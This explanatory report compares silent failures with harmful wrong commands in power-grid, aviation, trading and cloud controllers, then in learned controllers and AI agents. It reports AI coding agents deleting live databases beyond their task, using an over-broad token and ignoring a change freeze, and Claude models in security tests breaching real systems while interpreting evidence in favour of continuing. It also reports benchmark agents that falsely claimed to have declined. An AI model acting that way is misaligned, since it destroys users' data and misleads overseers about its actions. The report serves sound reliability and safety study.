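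*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry security centre E-ISAC and the security training institute SANS, reports that at least 27 substations were disconnected, and probably more. The total must be higher, because one company alone reported 30, which were disconnected for three hours. The analysis rates the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outages lasted only hours and affected a small share of the country's customers.

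The attackers also silenced equipment by wiping control-room computers and disabling the devices that carry commands to substations, so staff had to switch to manual operation. E-ISAC and SANS conclude that the breaker commands caused the outage and that the lost equipment only delayed recovery. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that actively works against safe operation, as well as one that has stopped.

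Ten years later, on December 29, 2025, attackers cut off at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland from the companies that run the local grids by damaging the equipment for remote monitoring and control. The farms kept producing electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security response team. CISA, quoted by CyberScoop, confirms that production continued without normal monitoring or control by the operator. In this silent failure, the sites ran on their own and the grid stayed stable, despite low temperatures and snowstorms.

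The contrast with Ukraine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two attacks differed in their targets as well as in the kind of failure. CERT Polska reports that the attackers in Poland had enough access to interrupt production, but that the grid would have stayed stable even without all 30 sites. Wrong commands might also have done little harm there. In Ukraine, the attackers opened breakers in the networks that supply customers directly.

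The attacks in Poland also involved more than silence. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack, on the same day in December, against a smaller plant that produces electricity and heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to plant staff, the attackers switched the plant's controllers to a stopped state. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about 7:00. Operators began recovery at about 7:30, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska found that the attackers remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10.

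The order to stop was a wrong command, but it left the turbine with a silent controller. The turbine shut down while the wind farms kept running, probably because the farms had lost only remote supervision and still had working local controls.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again seconds later.

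On October 29, 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described how MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight also had a false sensor reading and crashed after about six minutes, killing 157 people. In both crashes, the software worked as designed but acted on false data.

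The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same sensor fault the day before it crashed. The crew on that earlier flight switched off the motor MCAS used to move the stabilizer, adjusted the stabilizer by hand, and landed safely. On the flight that crashed, MCAS stayed active. The comparison isn't perfect, because the earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

The Ethiopian pilots also switched the motor off. Silencing a controller this way stops further wrong commands but doesn't reverse the earlier ones, and the pilots couldn't move the stabilizer back by hand at the speed they had reached. Flight data indicate that they switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

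### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router automatically split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the router's failure back nine years.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one function of the router but left its code on the servers.
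2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
3. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a flag that had once activated the old function.
4. On August 1, orders with this flag reached the eighth server. The old code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered that the customers' orders were complete.

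In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it still had to buy. It lost over $460 million. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing but couldn't quickly find their source, and they left the router running while they looked. They also removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there as well.

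Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If they had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

Disconnecting the router at the opening would have cost Knight part of a day's business, probably far less than $460 million, but staff had no procedure for deciding when to do it. According to the SEC, Knight had also lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes. Knight responded to that case of stale output by fixing only the system involved.

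### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and runs databases for other companies. Programs find these services through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. On October 19, 2025, at 11:48 PM Pacific time, AWS's own software deleted every address for its DynamoDB database in Northern Virginia, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

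A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three programs called Enactors put the lists into use. Before starting, each Enactor checks that its list is newer than the current one. One Enactor passed this check but then had an unusually long delay, during which a second Enactor installed a much newer list. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second Enactor, which was clearing out old lists, deleted that old list while it was in use. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

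AWS runs three Enactors so that the service can survive the failure of one. The fault occurred because two were active at once, so the redundancy meant to protect against a silent Enactor made a wrong action possible.

AWS says its engineers began investigating immediately. They found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours because other systems had fallen behind or lost contact with the servers they managed.

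These after-effects included both lost contact and wrong commands. The software that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with them. Virtual machines that were already running continued normally, much like the Polish wind farms, but customers couldn't start new ones. Later, a system that checks the health of load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The machines failed the test, so the system took working capacity out of service, as a relay does when it trips a healthy line. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36.

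AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond successfully, but the design did not account for invalid responses. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses. The site accepted them and blocked legitimate customers from their support cases for almost three hours.

### AI agents that deleted live data

AI coding agents can run commands on a company's systems as well as write software. On April 24, 2026, one of them deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, founder Jer Crane says the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Farrant (2026) writes in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the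 deletion took nine seconds and that no human had approved it.

The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. When it had a problem with login credentials, it tried to solve it on its own by using an access token, a digital key to the cloud provider's systems. Techzine reports that the token was meant for a limited function but in practice carried broad permissions. The agent could therefore do much more than its task required.

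The extent of the damage is less certain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. TechYes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026), a short news item, says the data were eventually recovered. It also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation. That explanation was generated after the event and may not describe the real cause.

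In an earlier case, Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that the agent in Replit, another AI coding tool, had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze was evidently only an instruction and didn't block the agent's commands. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (OECD, 2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, lost 2.5 years of data in March 2026 when Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration.

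All three accounts come mainly from the people who lost the data, so they are less thoroughly checked than the findings on Knight Capital. But they agree that the agents were technically able to delete live data and did so during work that didn't call for it.

### The alarm system that failed in Ohio

On August 14, 2003, the control-room alarm system of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working at 14:14. The system was meant to warn operators when equipment failed or exceeded its limits. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that nothing detected the failure. Computer support staff first learned of a problem at 14:54, but they still did not realize that the alarms had failed.

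The first of three major lines failed at 15:05, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The engineering magazine ENR reports that control room operators understood what was happening only at 15:41, when their lights flickered. Another important line, Sammis-Star, tripped at 16:05:57, and the cascade spread across the region within minutes. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

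This case is an exception to the idea that silence is easier to detect than wrong output. A working alarm system also produces no alarms on a quiet afternoon, so the operators couldn't tell that theirs had failed. The silence was in effect a false report that the grid was fine. A heartbeat signal could have shown whether the alarm system was still working.

The silence did no damage for the first 51 minutes but became dangerous when lines began to fail, as the severity ratio would suggest. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. ENR writes that by 15:41 it was too late to stabilise the grid, but Sammis-Star didn't trip for almost another 25 minutes, so the operators probably still had time for this drastic step. After an hour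 and a half without alarms, they didn't know they needed it.

Silence was one failure that day, but relays also helped spread the cascade by disconnecting heavily loaded lines that had no fault. NERC rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. One could also blame human omissions at Knight Capital, where a second technician could have found the missed server by checking the installation.

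### How long did it take to notice and to stop?

| Incident | What the system could do | Noticed after | Stopped or restored after | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Open substation breakers | Not reported | Several hours | 225,000 customers lost power |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Send data and receive remote commands | Not reported | Not reported | Equipment damaged, production unaffected |
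| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | Run a turbine and water treatment | At most about 30 minutes | Short outage, exact time not reported | No customers lost heat or power |
| Lion Air, 2018 | Push the nose down | During take-off | Never | 189 deaths |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders without approval | At the market's opening | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| AWS, 2025 | Change or delete service addresses | Immediately (cause found after 50 minutes) | 2 hours 37 minutes (14.5 hours in all) | Many cloud services disrupted |
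| PocketOS, 2026 | Delete live data and backups | Not reported | Deletion complete in 9 seconds | 30-hour outage |
| Ohio, 2003 | Warn operators | 87 minutes | Not before the cascade | Blackout in an area with 50 million people |

Noticing a wrong command early helps only if someone can stop it before most of the damage is done. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its router ran. If the losses had grown evenly, stopping it after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. At PocketOS, no human could have reacted within nine seconds, so the damage depended on what the access token allowed and whether any backup was out of the agent's reach. In Ohio, by contrast, staff had 51 minutes to discover the failure before it contributed to any harm.

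The times are not strictly comparable. Investigators measured them from different starting points, and "stopped" means when the wrong commands ended at Knight, but when service returned in Ukraine and at AWS.

### Why harmless silences are missing

Incidents usually become public because they did harm, which makes wrong commands look more common than they are. Suppose an industry has 1,000 silent failures and 100 wrong commands a year, and that 1 percent of the silences and 20 percent of the wrong commands do harm. If only harmful events become public, the public record contains 10 silences and 20 wrong commands. Wrong commands then make up two-thirds of the public record but only about 9 percent of all failures.

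The same selection can exaggerate how often wrong commands occur and understate how much more dangerous a wrong command is than a silence. If every harmful event in the example does the same damage, the listed silences look as bad as the listed wrong commands. But the list leaves out 990 harmless silences and only 80 harmless wrong commands. When those are included, an average wrong command does 20 times as much expected damage as an average silence.

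People can also misclassify an incident. The smaller Polish plant was under maintenance on the day of the attack, so its staff first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated the shutdown as a possible attack because it knew of the other incidents that day. Without that knowledge, the shutdown might have remained on record as a maintenance error.

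Routine reporting gives a better picture of controllers going silent than news reports do. NERC's 2024 statistics, for example, include the 42 harmless failures of energy management systems mentioned earlier. A list compiled from news reports would probably include the Ohio failure but none of those 42.

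## Do learned controllers fail by acting wrongly rather than by going silent?

Public records leave out too many harmless failures to show how a type of controller usually fails, so its design and training are better evidence. A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples or simulated trials instead of rules that an engineer wrote. By default, it keeps issuing commands in situations its training didn't cover, so its typical failure is active misoperation. Designers can change this default, and some AI agents already go silent fairly often.

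### An action for every input

Engineers call the part of a learned controller that chooses actions its policy. A policy is a function that takes in measurements and returns an action. Usually this function is a neural network, a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs whose numbers come from training. The arithmetic gives a result for any input. If the network controls a generator, the result is a set point in megawatts. If it picks from a list of actions, it computes a score $f_k$ for each action and converts the scores into probabilities:

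$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}.$$

The network's action probabilities always add up to one, so it always has an action to choose. "Do nothing" can be one of those actions, but the network picks it only if training gave it a high score in that situation. An optimisation program, by contrast, can report that no solution meets its limits.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains how networks behave outside their training data. A ReLU network, a common type, divides its inputs into regions and applies a straight-line formula in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so their formulas still apply to inputs far from the training data. Suppose a network learns $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3, and its last line passes through the correct values at 2.5 and 3. That line has a slope of 5.5, so at $x=10$ the network returns 47.5 instead of 100, and nothing in the output shows that it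 is a guess.

Simple hand-written controllers have the same weakness, since a governor's formula also gives an output for an impossible frequency reading. But an engineer can see from the formula what the governor will do at 70 hertz and add a limit, whereas a neural network's response to such a reading is a by-product of training.

### Confidence far from the training data

An obvious remedy is to stop the controller whenever its highest probability is low. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this can't work in general. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually it stays in one outer region, where every score changes in a straight line. With two possible actions, the probability of the preferred one is then

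$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m\alpha + a)}},$$

where $m\alpha + a$ is the difference between the two scores. With $m = 0.5$ and $a = 0$, the probability is 62 percent at $\alpha=1$, 92 percent at $\alpha=5$ and over 99 percent at $\alpha=10$. The network becomes more confident as the input becomes less like anything in its training data. Hein and colleagues showed that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network.

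The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values and most meter readings have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't show how overconfident a real controller would be. It also doesn't apply to some kinds of network, such as radial basis function networks. Their scores depend on the distance to stored examples, and far from those examples all the probabilities become nearly equal.

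Later work found that the problem can be partly fixed and is somewhat less severe than it looked. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network's outputs and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant close to the best single guess possible without seeing the input.

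For a controller, such a constant would have much the same effect as silence. The area described earlier uses 200 megawatts and imports most of it over three lines. Suppose the right local output was 80 megawatts in 90 percent of the training cases and 100 in the rest, when a line had failed. The constant that minimises squared error is 82. If a line fails in circumstances the learned controller doesn't recognise, an output of 82 leaves each remaining line carrying 59 megawatts, compared with 60 if the controller is silent. Both loads exceed the lines' limit of 50.

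### Why guessing beats abstaining

Language models, which generate text and can also issue commands as agents, can abstain by writing "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models do this too rarely because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. For example, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while an abstention scores zero.

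A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Below the confidence threshold $t$, abstaining is better.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score of a 10 percent guess | Expected score of an 80 percent guess |
|---|---|---|---|
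| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50 percent | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75 percent | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90 percent | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth could give partial credit for abstaining. The argument depends on developers selecting and training models for high scores on such tests, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to measure.

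An experiment in the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how this scoring penalizes caution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four models 4,326 factual questions, then added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their rounded scores.

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
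|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 and 61 | 28 and 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 and 42 | 44 and 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 and 36 | 47 and 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 and 34 | 30 and 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question included the penalty, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check and would have done better by never answering.

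The argument applies less directly to a controller trained in a grid simulator, where a wrong command can cause a simulated blackout, which lowers the reward without any special penalty. But if the simulator has no option to hand over to an operator or a backup, the controller can't learn to do so, however large the penalty for wrong commands.

### Does more reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dog's dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model passes if it points out the missing information or otherwise avoids a definite answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

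Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built on, even in mathematics and science. Raising one reasoning model's budget from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning text often contained doubts but ended in a definite answer. An instruction listing the situations that call for abstention helped.

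These models are old, and a wrong answer to a question has no effect until someone acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models as tool-using agents in 42 simulated environments, on 263 automatically generated pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. An agent passes only if it completes the safe version and explicitly declines the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

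The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Agents handled 81 percent of the safe versions correctly but only 59 percent of the others.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Closest equivalent in a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Declined or asked for clarification | 59.9% | Hands over to an operator |
| Stopped without explanation | 17.8% | Silent failure |
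| Carried on and delivered a wrong result | 19.7% | Active misoperation |
| Acted, then reported that it had declined | 2.6% | Active misoperation with a false status report |

44 percent of the failures were silent, which is strong evidence against the idea that learned systems fail only by acting. The share of silent failures also varied a lot between models. Kimi K2.5 stopped without explanation in 38 percent of its runs. About half the tasks were only requests for information, so many of the wrong results were false reports rather than harmful actions.

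Some details are less reassuring for connecting such an agent to equipment. Agents did worst when two sources of evidence conflicted, as they do when some measurements are falsified, and passed 28 percent of those pairs. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had received that information. Agents were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with requests for a report. In one simulated task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a low account balance prevented it.

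*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. Across 90 tasks, nine models often pursued unsafe or impossible goals, and instructing them to reflect first reduced this only a little.

### Evidence that did not stop the task

In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined four incidents, all during security tests, in which its Claude models had plenty of evidence that they should stop. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

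Anthropic identifies two problems, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task although this could do harm. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same outputs without the task history were much more likely to interpret them as coming from real systems. The information was therefore available, and the model's earlier actions seem to have affected how it interpreted that information.

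An internal research model stopped when it concluded that the systems were real, but in most re-runs it carried on. In an incident that Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. If the test offered no working way to stop, that failure was partly due to the test's design.

The assessment doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. The tests instructed the models to attack something, and only seven runs were involved. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent may not carry over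 to real systems.

### Outages, refusals and hand-overs

Learned controllers also go silent for the same reasons as other software. If a controller runs on a remote server, a lost connection or an outage like the one at AWS stops its commands. A large model may take so long to respond that the receiving device stops waiting, and longer reasoning makes this more likely. The *AgentAbstain* figures measure what agents do while their servers are working, so they probably understate how often these controllers would go silent in practice.

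Engineers can also make a controller hand over to a backup when its inputs look unfamiliar. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for a local power network that hands over to a conventional optimisation program when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The researchers collect test situations in which a learned controller does clearly worse than a reference policy, then choose a threshold that sends nearly all of them to the backup, for example 95 percent if they accept a 5 percent miss rate. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes another design that predicts which states the system could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous.

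Such detectors can work well. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a monitor detected over 97 percent of previously unknown failures in robots that move and handle objects. It learned only from successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's planned actions stay consistent from one moment to the next, while a second model tracks task progress.

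But detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), many detectors test whether an input produces unusual activity inside the neural network, which is different from testing whether the input itself is unusual, so some errors are unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, although it finds the general problem less hopeless than earlier theory suggested. False measurements create this overlap when they are consistent with one another and describe normal grid conditions, because they then look like familiar inputs to the detector.

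*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and teach operators to ignore alerts. If a controller sends a command every five minutes and the detector raises a false alarm on 1 percent of them, the controller hands over to its backup unnecessarily about 1,050 times a year. These hand-overs do little harm if the backup is good, but if each one disconnects a plant, the detector acts like a relay that trips healthy lines.

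### Training a model to stop

The best evidence that design matters comes from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A success earned 1 and an error earned 0. A safe fallback, such as admitting ignorance or retreating to a safe position, earned $c$, a value between 0 and 1.

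With standard training methods, this simple scheme often failed. In a maze where the model could either solve the puzzle or walk to a safe square nearby, its use of the safe square fell towards zero when the fallback reward was 0.1. At 0.3 and above, the model soon went to the safe square every time. Standard training learns from differences between outcomes, and a model that always falls back has no more successes to learn from. A small error in setting the reward can therefore determine whether a controller always goes silent or never does.

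Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximising

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of error. The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the success rate dropped by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious setting must have declined at least 73 percent of the problems, most of which the model would otherwise have got wrong.

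In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 cut errors from 17.0 to 6.0 percent and raised successes from 67.4 to 77.4 percent. Without that reward, errors were concentrated late in the game, when a risky move was the only way to earn a reward. The same incentive to take risks would be dangerous in a controller facing a cascade.

The trained models also wrote in their reasoning that they weren't confident, and then declined to answer. Reasoning can support abstention when training rewards it. The experiments used small models and didn't include coding agents or long tasks. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off in question answering, where moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

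### A property of learning or a choice of design?

Most of the tendency to act comes from design. Engineers decide whether a controller can hand over control, how to score that choice, and which kind of network to use. OpenAI, which employed three of the four researchers who made the 2025 scoring argument, also writes that confident false answers aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. Recent models' results in the *AgentAbstain* tests also support this view. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models became better at declining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at declining.

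Developers use situations they already have data on to teach a model or detector when to stop, so its decisions are least reliable in new situations, where the controller most needs them. Design can reduce this problem with learning but probably not remove it.

The right amount of caution also depends on the state of the grid. In the example with three lines, after one line has failed, silence loses 120 megawatts, the right command loses nothing, and a wrong cut of 40 megawatts loses 160. Acting is better than silence if the controller's confidence in its command, $p$, is above 25 percent, because $120p$ then exceeds $40(1-p)$. On a quiet day, the right command might save the equivalent of 1 megawatt while the wrong one still loses 160, so the threshold is over 99 percent. A controller with one fixed threshold would act too readily on quiet days or too rarely in emergencies. Emergencies are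 also when its inputs least resemble its training data, so a controller that stops whenever its confidence is low will tend to go silent when silence loses the most power.

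## How much damage could an AI coordinator do by acting badly?

An AI coordinator is an AI system that sends commands or set points to many devices, control areas or infrastructures. Using the losses from the three-line example, one harmful command every ten years, if nobody stopped it, would cause about 12 times the losses of ten silences every year. On a grid that needs frequent corrections, silence could cause greater losses than harmful commands. Both cases are still hypothetical, since US grid companies publicly describe using AI mostly for forecasting and advice.

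### What AI may do on a grid in 2026

An AI system on a grid can forecast, advise an operator, act after an operator approves, or act alone. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations that help them decide faster. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between the utility Santee Cooper and Google on AI forecasting. Wills writes in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* that AI in power stations helps find faulty equipment and supports operators' decisions.

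None of these uses requires the AI to send commands. They are all American, so they don't show how much authority AI has elsewhere.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI outputs that are uneven or can't be audited are holding back wider use. One expert in the article warns that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. The rules are less of a barrier, since almost all of NERC's cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, according to a post on Energy Central, a power industry website. Utilities still aren't free to use AI wherever they like.

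AI may get more authority soon. The US energy department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Even an AI that only advises can cause a wrong command if the operator accepts bad advice. Utility Dive reports that New York auditors have cited a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. An operator who depends on the advice will probably catch fewer of its mistakes and cope less well when it stops.

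### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Simulators can show what might happen if AI acted alone. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with European grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a set of simulator tests. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning and measured how long each kept a simulated grid running, up to one month. At each five-minute step, a controller could switch a line or change how equipment connects inside a substation. A line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects. The run ends when the grid can't meet demand or splits apart.

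One version of each controller could act at any time, and another could act only when some line carried at least 95 percent of its capacity. The table gives the average share of the month that the grid survived with controllers trained by two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO.

| Simulated grid | DQN, free to act | DQN, idle below 95% | PPO, free to act | PPO, idle below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
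| 14 substations | 7% | 86% | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 4% | 14% | 6% | 17% |
| 118 substations, random line failures | 7% | 19% | 4% | 18% |

On the smallest grid, the DQN controller lasted about two days when it could act at any time and about 26 when it had to do nothing while the grid was healthy. It could choose from only 50 actions, which the researchers had picked because they tended to keep the grid running. Unnecessary actions on a healthy grid probably explain much of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the rule also applied during training, which changed what the controller learned.

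On the two larger grids, no controller lasted a third of the month on average. The best ones also restored the grid's original layout after each emergency. Controllers that adjusted generators without switching anything lasted at most 25 percent of the month.

*RL2Grid*, by Marchesini and colleagues, comes close to modeling cascades caused by an AI coordinator's wrong commands. It has learned controllers, which the cascade models of Buldyrev, Korkali, Wang and their colleagues lack, and a bad action by a controller can start a cascade. But the paper reports how long the grid survived, not how much demand it lost, so its results don't include the losses needed to calculate a severity ratio. Its controllers also act badly because they learned poorly, whereas an attacker would look for the most harmful action.

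*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) compares learned controllers with one that does nothing, which is close to a silent controller on a grid that holds its settings. In 100 simulations of up to three weeks each, the grid lasted 5.5 days on average when the controller did nothing and 13.5 days with a PPO controller. With simpler controllers that had learned to imitate the PPO controller, one of them a decision tree, the grid lasted 16.4 days. The PPO controller completed 37 of the 100 runs, and its imitators completed 59.

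A controller that failed in 63 percent of runs was still much better than no commands at all. These counts don't show how many of the failures came from a wrong action and how many from a disturbance that no action could have contained.

Results also vary widely between test set-ups. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 16 versions of a PPO controller that completed none of their runs and survived less than 5 percent of the time steps. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible actions. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) reports over 60,000 for a grid with only 59 lines, used in the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, an early test of such controllers.

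### Language-model agents with grid tools

Language models given a grid engineer's tools mostly failed in a different way. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find the 20 most dangerous double outages on the 39-bus test grid. Each model could simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and adjust generators in advance to reduce the danger.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
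|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% |
| Most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

None of the four models adjusted a generator, although a simple script that did so reduced the overloads somewhat. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight trials. In a control room, these failures to act would resemble the silent alarm system in Ohio. An operator who received GPT-5.5's list would not learn about most of the worst pairs.

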